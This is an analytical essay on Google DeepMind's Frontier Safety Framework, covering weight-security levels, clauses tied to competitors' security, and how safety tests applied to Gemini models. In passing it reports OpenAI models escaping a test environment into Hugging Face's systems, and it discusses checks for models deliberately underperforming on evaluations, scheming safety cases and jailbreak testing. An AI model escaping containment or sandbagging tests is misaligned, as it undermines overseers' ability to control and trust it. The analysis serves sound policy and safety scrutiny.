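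People outside the company cannot easily check whether it has met a security goal. An auditor can find out whether an engineer acting alone could copy the weights, but deciding whether the whole system would stop ten professionals with $1 million and several months takes judgement, and the word "generally" leaves more room for judgement. The Framework does not require Google to list the benchmark measures it does not use and explain what it does instead, though this would make the claim easier to check and still leave Google its flexibility.

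The Framework also has no equivalent of a safety case for security. Google runs penetration tests, in which hired or in-house hackers try to break in, and improves its security based on the results. But the formal review before release covers the deployment mitigations, and Google does not specify who decides whether a model's weights are secured to the recommended level. A good safety case would cover security anyway, as claim C does in the CBRN example.

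### What SL3 and SL4 would take

According to RAND, a developer must assume, to reach SL3, that attackers already have some access or know about a flaw that the developer doesn't. It must keep the weights in a few central places and let staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. It must also hire an elite outside red team, give it access to the system's design and code, and set up decoys ("honeypots") that reveal intruders. At least two independent layers of defence must fail before anyone can take the weights. RAND extends this scrutiny to all the developer's suppliers, including those that provide air conditioners.

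SL4 requires developers to give up much more convenience and productivity. State attackers may know about many undisclosed software flaws, so a developer can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most important points. RAND calls for four independent layers of defence and for "confidential computing", in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running. The experts strongly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

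RAND's SL4 benchmark also includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. A thief could copy 2 terabytes of weights in about 33 minutes over a connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second. With a limit of 1 megabyte a second, the same theft would take about 23 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice. Some of the experts thought such limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

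They also disagreed on more basic matters. Some argued that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. They broadly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed somewhat on SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, and opinions ranged between the two. A promise to be generally aligned with SL4 is therefore much vaguer than one to be generally aligned with SL2.

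### What level developers have reached

There is very little public evidence of how well AI companies protect their weights. In the Framework, Google writes that its security "may commonly exceed" the recommended levels and describes its measures as state of the art, but does not say which RAND level they meet.

The most direct estimate comes from *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by a leader of a task force that wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within three years. Thiergart thought that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal impression from May 2025, and Thiergart acknowledged that no company had published such information. Thiergart was also campaigning for stronger security, though people in that position often know the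 companies' defences better than most outsiders.

Google's history provides some evidence about the threats. RAND lists Google among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and describes Operation Aurora, a targeted attack that compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading American companies. Thiergart mentioned an engineer who had left Google with more than 500 confidential documents about chip design. Neither case involved model weights or shows how good Google's defences are now, but the second is the kind of insider theft that SL2 does not cover.

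If Thiergart's estimate was right and Google was among the better-protected companies, Level 2+ probably required Google to do little more than it was already doing by April 2026. SL4 would be a much bigger step, and Google would need to take it before a model could automate AI research. RAND warned that SL4 may require changes to how companies set up their data centres, and Google DeepMind acknowledged in February 2025 that building the necessary security "will take time". Yet version 3.1 allows Google to wait until a model reaches the CCL before choosing specific security measures, and it sets no deadline for reaching SL4.

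## Security that depends on what other developers do

Google may also decide that a model's weights are safe enough without reaching the recommended level. Since September 2025, one reason it can give is that other developers protect similar models no better. This exception allows the protection that Google accepts to rise or fall with the rest of the industry. It applies to the recommended levels, which otherwise look like the firmest standard in the Framework because each one refers to a numbered scale that Google does not control.

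### Four clauses about the rest of the field

Google DeepMind did not mention other developers' security in version 1.0, but it has since written four clauses that do. The names in the first column are labels for this comparison, not Google's own.

| Clause | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Google's adoption of its protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones | Dropped | Absent |
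| Field-wide effect | The recommended levels are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them | Same | Same |
| Adjustment | Google may change a level if, for example, a model is much like widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks" | The similar models must be publicly available and "have weaker security applied" | Same as 3.0 |
| Adequacy | None | Security below the recommended level can be adequate, for example if it matches that of similar models | Same, with "based on mitigations already in place" added |

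The reciprocity clause was the broadest, because it covered every protocol in the Framework. Read literally, it would have let Google stop testing its models for dangerous capabilities if its competitors did not test theirs. Google DeepMind probably meant something narrower, since the clause came at the end of a passage about safeguards that lose much of their value unless everyone adopts them. Version 3.0 kept the point about the safeguards' value but dropped the warning that Google's own conduct might depend on what other developers did.

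The field-wide clause describes effects and does not by itself justify weaker security. For models that can fully automate AI research, Google DeepMind adds that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", but it does not say what it will do if other developers refuse. It could adopt SL4 alone and hope that others follow, or it could treat their refusal as a reason to stay at a lower level. The reciprocity clause favoured the second option, and the adequacy clause still permits it.

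Google DeepMind kept the adjustment clause in version 3.0 but changed the reason for it. In version 2.0, it described its CCLs as conservative and was unsure how far they would translate into real harm. If similar models had been widely used without contributing to severe harm, that would be some evidence that the danger was smaller than Google DeepMind had thought. The evidence would be weak, because severe attacks are rare and attackers don't usually reveal which tools they used, but it would be evidence about the danger itself. In version 3.0, the reason is that higher security has little marginal benefit when similar models have less of it.

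The two wordings can lead to opposite results. Suppose a thief steals a rival's model that has reached the CBRN CCL, and a terrorist group uses it in an attack. Under version 2.0, Google could no longer cite that model as a reason to lower its recommended level, because the model had contributed to severe harm. Under version 3.0, Google could still cite it, and the theft would strengthen its argument.

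The adequacy clause matters most, because it is part of the rule for accepting a model's risk. It lets Google fall short of what it recommends to everyone without using the adjustment clause to change that recommendation. It is also looser than the adjustment clause, because the other models do not have to be public and need only have similar capabilities "or risk profiles". Google does not specify how many such models there must be, or whether it must match the best-protected or the worst-protected of them. Presumably through an oversight, it also does not exclude its own older models, although it specifies a "non-Google" model when it compares safeguards before a release.

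The wording that Google DeepMind added in version 3.1 is ambiguous. The rule now allows Google to find its security adequate "based on mitigations already in place, if they match or exceed" the security of similar models. Most likely this means that Google compares its existing measures with those of other developers. But "based on mitigations already in place" follows "e.g." and is followed by a comma, so it could be a separate example. Google could then find its existing security adequate without comparing it with anyone else's.

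The adjustment and adequacy clauses also let Google go below the recommended security level, regardless of what competitors do, if it judges that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. Version 2.0 already allowed Google to adjust a level for this reason, and version 3.0 also allowed it to accept a model's risk for the same reason. Security levels no longer apply once the weights are public. Google would still have to satisfy its rule on deployment mitigations, which would be difficult for a dangerous model that anyone could download. Google has not published a method for weighing the benefits against the risks.

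### The case for acting together

In its post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind called security "a collective-action problem", because one developer's precautions are worth much less if the others do not take them. Suppose five developers hold equally capable models, and each has a 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

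If one developer invests heavily in security and cuts its own chance of a theft to 2%, the chance of at least one theft across all five developers falls only to 60%, because thieves can still target the other four. If all five make the same investment, that chance falls to 10%.

Each developer's investment also achieves more when others have already invested. The first developer to invest lowers the overall chance by about 7 percentage points, and the fifth by about 17. If the investment costs every developer the same, the first gets the smallest reduction for its money.

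A developer acting alone could achieve even less than this. A thief who picks the easiest target will avoid the careful developer and rob one of the others, so the overall chance of theft may hardly change. The careful developer may also fall behind, since strict security slows research. Anthropic's counterpart to the Framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), warns that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. If the same happened with security, the most capable models could end up with the companies that protect them worst.

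This is a strong argument for common standards and explains why Google addresses its levels to the whole field, but it is a weaker argument for letting Google do less when others do less. Even in the example, the first developer removes about a ninth of the total risk by itself, which could be well worth the cost if a theft would be catastrophic.

### When acting alone is worth more

The calculation counts only the first theft. That makes sense if one stolen copy soon reaches everyone who wants it, for instance if the thief posts it online. But a state would probably keep its copy secret, and a criminal gang might sell it to a single buyer. A second theft then gives the model to someone who didn't already have it and does further harm.

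If every theft does the same harm, the number of thefts is a better measure than the chance of at least one. The five developers in the example have an average of one theft a year between them. If one developer becomes careful, the average falls to 0.82, and this reduction of 0.18 is the same whether the other four are careless or careful. In that case there is no collective-action problem in Google's sense, because the value of one company's security doesn't depend on anyone else's. The real situation is probably between the two cases, since some thieves would publish the weights and others would keep them.

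The number of rivals also matters. A developer that is the only one with a certain capability can lower the overall chance of a theft from 20% to 2% by taking precautions. With one careless rival, the same precautions lower the chance from 36% to 22%. This fall of 14 percentage points is still most of the 18 the developer could achieve without a rival. The benefit nearly vanishes only when there are many careless rivals, falling to about 2 points with ten.

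Google's wording does not follow this pattern. Under the adjustment clause, a single similar model with weaker security is enough to suggest that the benefit of higher security is "limited". But that model's weights may not have been stolen, and until they are, Google's precautions may be all that keeps the capability from thieves.

Google has a good reply when a developer has a clear lead. The adjustment and adequacy clauses both require a similar model for comparison, so a developer alone at the frontier cannot use its competitors as an excuse. But the field-wide clause has no such limit. It describes the recommended levels as of limited use unless everyone applies them, which is wrong for a developer with a lead.

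### When open-weight models catch up

A lead in capability may not last long. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and once such an "open-weight" model is as capable as Google's, nobody needs to steal Google's. The benefit of securing a model therefore depends on how soon an equivalent appears.

If an open-weight model catches up after three months, a developer with careless security, whose risk of theft is 20% a year, has about a 5% chance of a theft before then. Careful security cuts that to about 0.5%. If catching up takes six months, careful security cuts the chance from about 11% to about 1%. After that, anyone can download an equivalent model. A company that takes on the heavy burdens of SL4 may therefore only modestly reduce the chance that someone gets a dangerous capability a few months early.

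The value of those months depends on the capability. Software companies could use the new model for six months to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers have anything like it. Three months would do much less to prepare a country for a new biological threat, and the later publication of an equally capable model would probably be more dangerous than the theft. For automated AI research, a short lead could be extremely valuable, because the holder could use it to build something far more powerful. A thief who got the model at the start of those three months would have the same opportunity.

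A thief could also get further ahead than a comparison of public models suggests, because a company must protect a model's weights from the time it trains the model, often well before release, and some models are never released. A similar overall benchmark score does not show that an open-weight model has reached a particular CCL. By the time open-weight developers catch up with one of Google's models, Google may have a better one that needs full protection.

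It would therefore be reasonable to relax security for an old model while keeping strict security for a new one. The Framework leaves open whether an adjustment would distinguish between models in this way. Google recommends a security level for each CCL, and a CCL sets a minimum capability with no upper limit. If an open-weight model only just reached the CBRN CCL, Google could sensibly conclude that an equally capable model of its own needs less protection. But if Google lowered the recommended level for the whole CCL, the lower level would also apply to later models that were far more dangerous.

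### What happens when everyone may match everyone else

Google has to know how good a competitor's security is before it can match it. METR found in December 2025 that eleven of the twelve published safety policies included measures to protect model weights. But a policy describes what a company intends to do, which doesn't show whether a thief could get past its defences, and companies have good reason to keep the details of those defences secret.

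Sometimes a company doesn't know how good its own defences are. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Although this was a failure to contain a model rather than a theft of weights, competitors could hardly have judged OpenAI's defences better than OpenAI did.

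Google probably knows more than the public about other developers' security, because it can learn from industry groups, governments and people who have worked elsewhere. But the Framework sets no standard of evidence for comparing Google's security with theirs. If Google underestimates a competitor's security, it may settle for weaker security than the competitor has. The competitor cannot easily correct this error without revealing how its defences work.

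A larger problem arises if every developer adopts the same rule. Suppose five developers have models for which Google recommends SL3. Four are at SL3, each with a 2% yearly chance of a theft, and the fifth is at SL2, with a 20% chance. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 26%. If the rule lets the four match the least secure model and they all drop to SL2, the chance rises to 67%.

Once all five developers are at SL2, the rule gives none of them a reason to return to SL3. Each matches the others, so each can call its security adequate. A developer that returned to SL3 would bear the extra burden alone and do more than the rule required. The written recommendation would still be SL3, and every company could truthfully report that it had followed its policy.

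The rule does not start this decline by itself. If all five developers begin at SL3, they can stay there indefinitely, because none can point to a less secure model. But a single company with poor security, perhaps a new one that never published a policy, would give the others a reason to lower theirs.

Google could object that this reading is uncharitable. The clause refers to matching "other models", which might mean most or all similar models, and in the example Google would then have to stay at SL3. The clause also permits Google to match other models but doesn't require it to, and Google may well keep stronger security than its competitors. If so, the clause may never matter for the lower levels. It is more likely to matter for SL4, which would be expensive and few developers are likely to reach first.

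Companies also have selfish reasons to protect their weights, whatever their competitors do. A thief could sell the model, copy its methods or embarrass its owner. These reasons should keep security from falling very far, but they don't include harm to the public. Suppose a theft would cost Google $1 billion and the public another $20 billion. Cutting the annual chance of theft from 20% to 2% would then save Google an expected $180 million a year and the public $3.6 billion. If the necessary security cost $500 million a year, Google would lose money by paying for it, even though the public would gain about seven times that amount. The recommended levels are most useful in this situation, but the adequacy clause weakens them there.

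### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have also written rules that depend on other developers, and both show that Google could have worded its own more carefully.

| | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What competitors' conduct can change | Google may accept weaker security if it matches that of similar models | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but they must stay more protective than the competitor's | Anthropic must match or exceed its competitors if they all have strong safety measures |
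| Evidence required | None specified | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic must have "strong evidence" about all the relevant competitors |

OpenAI's rule covers safeguards in general, which elsewhere in its framework include security controls. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The change divided experts on AI safety and security.

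Two of the rule's conditions would still slow a decline in protection. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the competitor it cites, so it could not drop to the lowest level in the five-developer example. It also has to announce the change, which would give governments, customers and other developers a chance to object. The Framework does not require Google to tell anyone when it relies on the adequacy clause.

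OpenAI's rule also has a gap. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, using public evidence about how those companies protect them. The conditions on relaxing safeguards do not clearly apply to this routine judgement, so the group could give weight to a competitor's poor safeguards without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

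The rule may not last much longer, because at the end of September 2026 OpenAI was still working on a new version of its framework to codify its newer practices. On 1 September it was still applying the existing version, under which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic has taken the collective-action argument further than Google. Its earlier policies committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations used to be unilateral commitments.

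For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks protecting the public would probably require security roughly in line with SL4, the level Google recommends. Like Google, it does not commit to reaching that level if other developers do not. On its own, it plans to carry out ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which may or may not lead to SL4.

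Anthropic keeps a minimum level of protection that does not depend on competitors, while Google's adequacy clause has no such minimum. Anthropic will maintain or improve its existing protections, which include several security controls, for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's clauses on competitors also differ from Google's in that they describe when the company must do more, not less. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it must delay development and release until it has one or loses its lead. This covers the case in which acting alone achieves the most. If all competitors with such models can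 make strong safety arguments, Anthropic must reduce overall risk at least as much as they do, and again delay until it can. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to equal it, but need not delay.

In the five-developer example, if one developer reached SL3 at a reasonable cost, this last rule would require the others to try to reach it too. Google's rule would instead let that developer drop back to SL2.

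The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that its commitments to delay don't cover every situation. If several companies are close together at the frontier and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its commitments do not cover, but it does not promise one. A single careless company can thus release Anthropic from its strongest obligations, much as it can give Google a reason to accept weaker security.

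Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. The three companies' policies differ in their effects when evidence is poor. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it can confirm that a competitor has been careless. Anthropic takes on extra obligations only when it has good evidence of its own lead or of its competitors' safety measures, so a lack of evidence tends to leave it with fewer obligations. Google has not specified whether doubt should lead to stricter or looser safeguards.

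A conditional promise would suit the collective-action argument better. Google could promise to protect its automated AI researchers at SL4 once, say, three named competitors made the same promise and let an independent auditor check it. Google would not have to bear the burden alone, and each competitor would know that its own agreement helped to bind the others. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors comes close, although it doesn't require anyone else to agree first. Google's clauses set out when it may provide less security than it recommends, but not what other developers would have to do for it to guarantee the recommended level.

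## How the tests were applied to Gemini models

For most of the Framework's history, Google's largest models stayed below every CCL, though several models set off alerts. Nobody therefore had to decide whether a model's safeguards were sufficient for a CCL. Gemini 4 Argon, released in autumn 2026, was the first serious test of that decision.

| Model | Date of model card | Framework version | Main result |
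|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 April 2025 (first card) | 2.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached; no CCL |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 2.0 | CBRN alert threshold reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached; no CCL |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 3.0 | Cyber alert threshold reached; below the cyber CCL |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 3.1 | CBRN and cyber CCLs not ruled out, according to press accounts |

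A model card is a short public document about a model's training, performance and limits. The dates after the first row come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, which lists when each card was last updated.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after version 2.0 of the Framework. It used its own tasks to test the model's hacking skills, and RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems, to test the model's ability to do AI research. According to the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, Google concluded that the model had not crossed the first-level thresholds for autonomy or uplift, or either of the two levels for deceptive alignment.

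The model crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift. Version 2.0 called for a response plan in that case, but not for a safety case arguing that the model's cyber safeguards were good enough. The AI Agent Index notes that Google said outside raters were among the people who attacked the Gemini app's safeguards, but did not name the raters.

The public could not see any of these results when the model came out. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had published no model card, in apparent violation of promises to the US government and international bodies. Google had agreed that its safety reports should cover tests for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and the results of adversarial testing. It had also signed up to a G7 code of conduct that includes public reporting on what advanced systems can do and where people should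 not use them.

Google published the first card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". By the 9 May version, Google had removed the promise of separate reports from the card's opening but still promised one technical report per model family.

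Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, found the first card too thin. He told Fortune that the missing results suggested Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He thought Google might instead have finished the tests but now withheld results until a model was available to all its users. Google still called Gemini 2.5 Pro a "preview", although it was making the model widely available to American college students.

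Under one of Bankston's explanations, Google had not finished testing, so it had released a model without knowing whether its ordinary safeguards were enough. Under the other, Google had finished, and only the public lacked that information. The late card is consistent with both, and the Framework did not show which was right because version 2.0 set no date for publishing results.

The "preview" label could also have mattered for safeguards, because version 2.0 had a gap for releases short of general availability. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a CCL, Google might have been able to give a preview to a large number of students before its reviewers had approved anything.

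Google has published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that covers scheming, not misuse. This is the inability case that the Framework cites. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside reviewers examined it. The reviewers brainstormed ways the model might cause harm, worked out four of them in detail, and searched for evidence against the case's claims. They also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion, and refined the three most promising.

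None of this would have been possible with a table of test scores, since a counter-case needs an argument to attack.

### From Deep Think to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The next alert, for CBRN, involved Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that uses more computing power for reasoning. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes strong results in science, knowledge and coding. Google judged that the model's knowledge of some CBRN scenarios was enough to reach the alert threshold.

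Seven weeks after the date on that card, Google rewrote the CBRN CCL in terms of expected harm. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new CCL in November 2025, but because the definition had changed, this is weak evidence that Google's models were still as far from the CCL as before.

The same problem affects the cyber results. Over ten months, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. A passage of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks company documents, reports "an increase in cyber capabilities compared to Gemini 3 Pro", but Google found that the model "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for the CCL".

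Three models in a row can pass the alert threshold without reaching the CCL if progress is slow, the gap between the threshold and the CCL is wide, or the CCL's definition changes. Google rewrote the cyber CCL between the first model and the second. Readers can't tell how much each explanation contributed, but Google could have shown this by scoring Gemini 3 Pro against both the old and new definitions.

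Google's only statement about safeguards in the same passage was that it would "continue to deploy mitigations in this domain". This is adequate under the Framework for a model below the CCL. But after ten months of cyber alerts, Google had published no standard for the safeguards a model at the CCL would need, although it had good reason to expect such a model.

Google published a separate Framework report for Gemini 3 Pro as well as a model card. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of safety documents from several developers, covers both. It proposes that an outside reader should be able to trace each step from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader gets a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace how the company reached it. In the cyber passage of the 3.1 Pro card,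 Google does not describe the safeguards or estimate what they achieve, so that step is missing.

Outside testers have tried to fill some of the gap. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (Richter, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro and three rival models on 73 harmless, open-ended science questions, worded as a novice might ask them. The results suggested that Gemini 3 Pro's ability to help had grown faster than its moderation. Harmless questions work well for measuring how much a novice could learn, and using them avoids publishing anything dangerous. They are less useful for testing safeguards, because a model should answer them. To learn what an attacker would get, testers also have to make requests the model should refuse and measure how often disguising them gets an answer.

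After Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google released a series of smaller and faster "Flash" models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the card from July 2026, states that the company was working on resistance to jailbreaks and had "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety". The August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, has the same sentence. Google may have strengthened the safeguards again between the two cards, or it may have copied the text. Both cards reasonably list the statement under known limitations, but it doesn't indicate how resistant the safeguards were before or after the change.

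### Argon goes to defenders first

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. In *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, Kovacs (2026) reported that its first users were a select group of trusted defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

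Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these users got the model without its cyber guardrails. Defenders have to find a weakness before they can fix it, and may need to write a working attack to confirm that it is real, so a model that refuses to help with these tasks is of little use to them.

Thirteen days later, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Google's model card and its post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), have the same date. Google's Safety and Security Report is dated October. The public therefore had safety documents at the general release, a clear improvement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The defenders, though, had started using the model before October, when the report appeared.

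If Argon had reached a TCL or CCL, both the release to defenders and the general release needed approval, and the two carry different risks. Google relies on safeguards in and around the model for the general release, but defenders get the model with its cyber guardrails off, so there Google relies on having chosen trustworthy organisations.

Even if Google chooses organisations well, it cannot fully control who uses their accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 organisations have access and each has a 1% chance a year of an attacker taking over an account. Google should then expect five takeovers a year, and each would give the attacker the model without its cyber guardrails. Google could still watch for suspicious use, because the model runs on its servers. But an attacker looking for a flaw in hospital software sends much the same requests as a defender, so the attacker is hard to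 spot before they exploit the flaw.

The benefit of giving defenders access first depends on how quickly they can act. Thirteen days is enough to find and report many flaws and to fix some of them. It is much less likely to be enough for hospitals and other users to install the fixes, so some of the flaws that defenders found would still have been unpatched when the general public got access. Keeping attackers from finding the same flaws therefore depended mainly on the public version's guardrails.

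### The CCL and TCL assessments

Press accounts reported that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the CBRN and cyber CCLs. They also reported that the model had solved all 12 simulated attacks.

A perfect score on 12 tasks is a strong but imprecise result. If the tasks were a random sample of similar attacks, the true success rate could be as low as 78% (at 95% confidence). A perfect score also cannot show whether the model only just managed the hardest task or could do far more. The score is only one input to the estimate of expected harm on which the cyber CCL depends.

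The phrase "could not rule out" matters because version 3.1's requirements apply to a model that *has reached* a level. The uncertainty makes less difference for CBRN, which has a TCL below the CCL. A model that may have reached the CCL has very probably reached the TCL, so Google would have to assess the residual risk either way, and the only open question is whether it also had to make a safety case. Cyber has no TCL. If Google counted Argon as just below the cyber CCL, the Framework would require nothing beyond ordinary safeguards, but if it counted Argon as having reached the CCL, the Framework would require a residual risk assessment, a safety case and Security Level 2+. Google's obligations could therefore depend on how it treats uncertainty, and the Framework has no rule for that.

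The sensible rule would be to treat a CCL as reached until tests show otherwise. Wrongly deciding not to write a safety case could leave a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, whereas writing an unnecessary one takes only some staff time.

The table of contents of Google's report matches the structure of version 3.1. It lists CCL assessments for CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation and loss of control (which covers AI research and misalignment), and TCL assessments only for CBRN and loss of control. The CCL assessment takes about eleven pages for harmful manipulation, the CCL that Google still calls exploratory, and about five for CBRN. The cyber assessment takes about two pages, with about one more for the threat models. Length is a poor guide to quality, but two pages are not much space for an estimate of expected harm with all its inputs.

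The CBRN part also has a section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did worse. This would make the model look less dangerous than it is, so it matters most where Google concludes that a model has not reached a CCL. Where Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, deliberate underperformance could only mean that the model is further above it.

Two findings on AI research appear in the headings. One is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the other is that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

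The two findings are compatible because the work people still do limits the overall pace. If a model did 40% of the work instantly and the remaining 60% took as long as before, the research would go about 1.7 times as fast. If the model did 70%, it would go 3.3 times as fast. A moderate increase in the share of work the model can do can therefore turn a modest speedup into a very large one.

The example also shows why a numerical threshold would help. If progress rose in proportion to the speed of the research, a factor of 1.7 would fall short of the doubling in version 2.0. Under version 3.1, somebody has to judge whether that increase is enough to reach the CCL.

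### How Google tested the safeguards

The report's chapter on misuse safeguards covers cyber and CBRN, the two areas in which Google reportedly could not rule out a CCL. The report has no corresponding section for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind divided the chapter into "coverage evaluations" and "adversarial robustness".

Judging by their names, coverage is presumably about whether the safeguards respond to the full range of dangerous requests, and robustness about whether they still respond when someone tries to get around them. A developer needs both. If safeguards block every request on 49 of 50 dangerous topics and none on the last, average coverage is 98%, but an attacker interested in the last topic succeeds every time without a jailbreak. Safeguards that cover all 50 topics also give little protection if a single jailbreak works on every one.

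Google also has a section on how it evaluates the severity of jailbreaks. This is better than only counting them, because ten jailbreaks that each work on one question may help an attacker less than a single universal one, and a jailbreak that yields a vague answer matters less than one that yields working instructions. According to the headings, the coverage tests are for CBRN, whereas the robustness tests are for "Chemical & Biological Harm". Google may have had good reasons to concentrate on those two areas, since they are probably where a model would help an attacker most, but the robustness tests would not by themselves show how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks for radiological or nuclear requests.

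These tests resemble the red-teaming that version 1.0 described for Deployment Level 2 more than two years earlier, except that version 3.1 does not require Google to set a target beforehand.

Argon's safeguards also include model training, checks while the model answers, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. Separate results for coverage and robustness would not show how often these safeguards fail together.

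Outside testers had a larger formal role than they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table of contents lists sections on independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation, a general section on external testing, and one on work with other third parties. The three domain-specific sections are all part of the assessments of what the model can do, and the chapter on misuse safeguards has no external testing section of its own. Outsiders may well have attacked the safeguards too, and the general section would be a natural place to describe it. It would matter a good deal if they had not, because Google's own red team works for the company that wants to release the model.

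### Is there an argument that the safeguards are sufficient?

If Google treated Argon as having reached a CCL, version 3.1 required a safety case before release. No section on misuse has "safety case" or "residual risk" in its title, or a title about who approved the release. The chapter on misuse safeguards ends with a "Conclusion" of at most one page, which is too short to set out a safety case. Google could have stated there, or in the executive summary, that its reviewers had approved one.

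Google did not have to publish the case, and some of the evidence would help attackers, because a description of which requests get past the safeguards is close to a set of instructions. But Google could publish most of the structure without that risk by stating the main claim, the assumed number of attackers, the share of them the safeguards stop and the level of risk it accepted, and leaving out the jailbreaks. Feakins and colleagues drew such a tree for a model in general without including instructions that attackers could use.

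The part of the report that looks most like a safety case concerns loss of control. Google wrote a "holistic assessment" of about ten pages, with sections on scope, details and key assumptions. Reviewers need the scope and assumptions to judge when an argument stops applying. Version 3.1 does not require a safety case for a model that has reached only the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, so Google may have published its fullest argument in the area where its own rules required the least. For CBRN and cyber, where it was unclear whether the model had reached a CCL, the headings show tests followed by a conclusion.

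The headings also don't indicate a fixed level of acceptable risk for misuse. The Framework doesn't set one, so any figure in the report would be one that Google adopted for Argon alone.

The "Safety and Security Mitigations" chapter has five parts: training, safeguards during use, monitoring and enforcement, AI control, and trusted access. None of these titles refers to protecting the model weights against theft. If Argon had reached the CBRN or cyber CCL, Google would recommend Security Level 2+. Google could say in one sentence that it had met this level without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

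The Framework allows Google to justify a release by pointing to a rival's weaker safeguards, which leaves the question of whether it did so for Argon. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, searched Google's two launch posts and the model card for nine names of rival models and found none in the text. The names appear only in images, including a table of 19 performance tests in which Argon leads outright on 13, ties on one and trails on five. Google itself ran the tests behind ten of Argon's scores.

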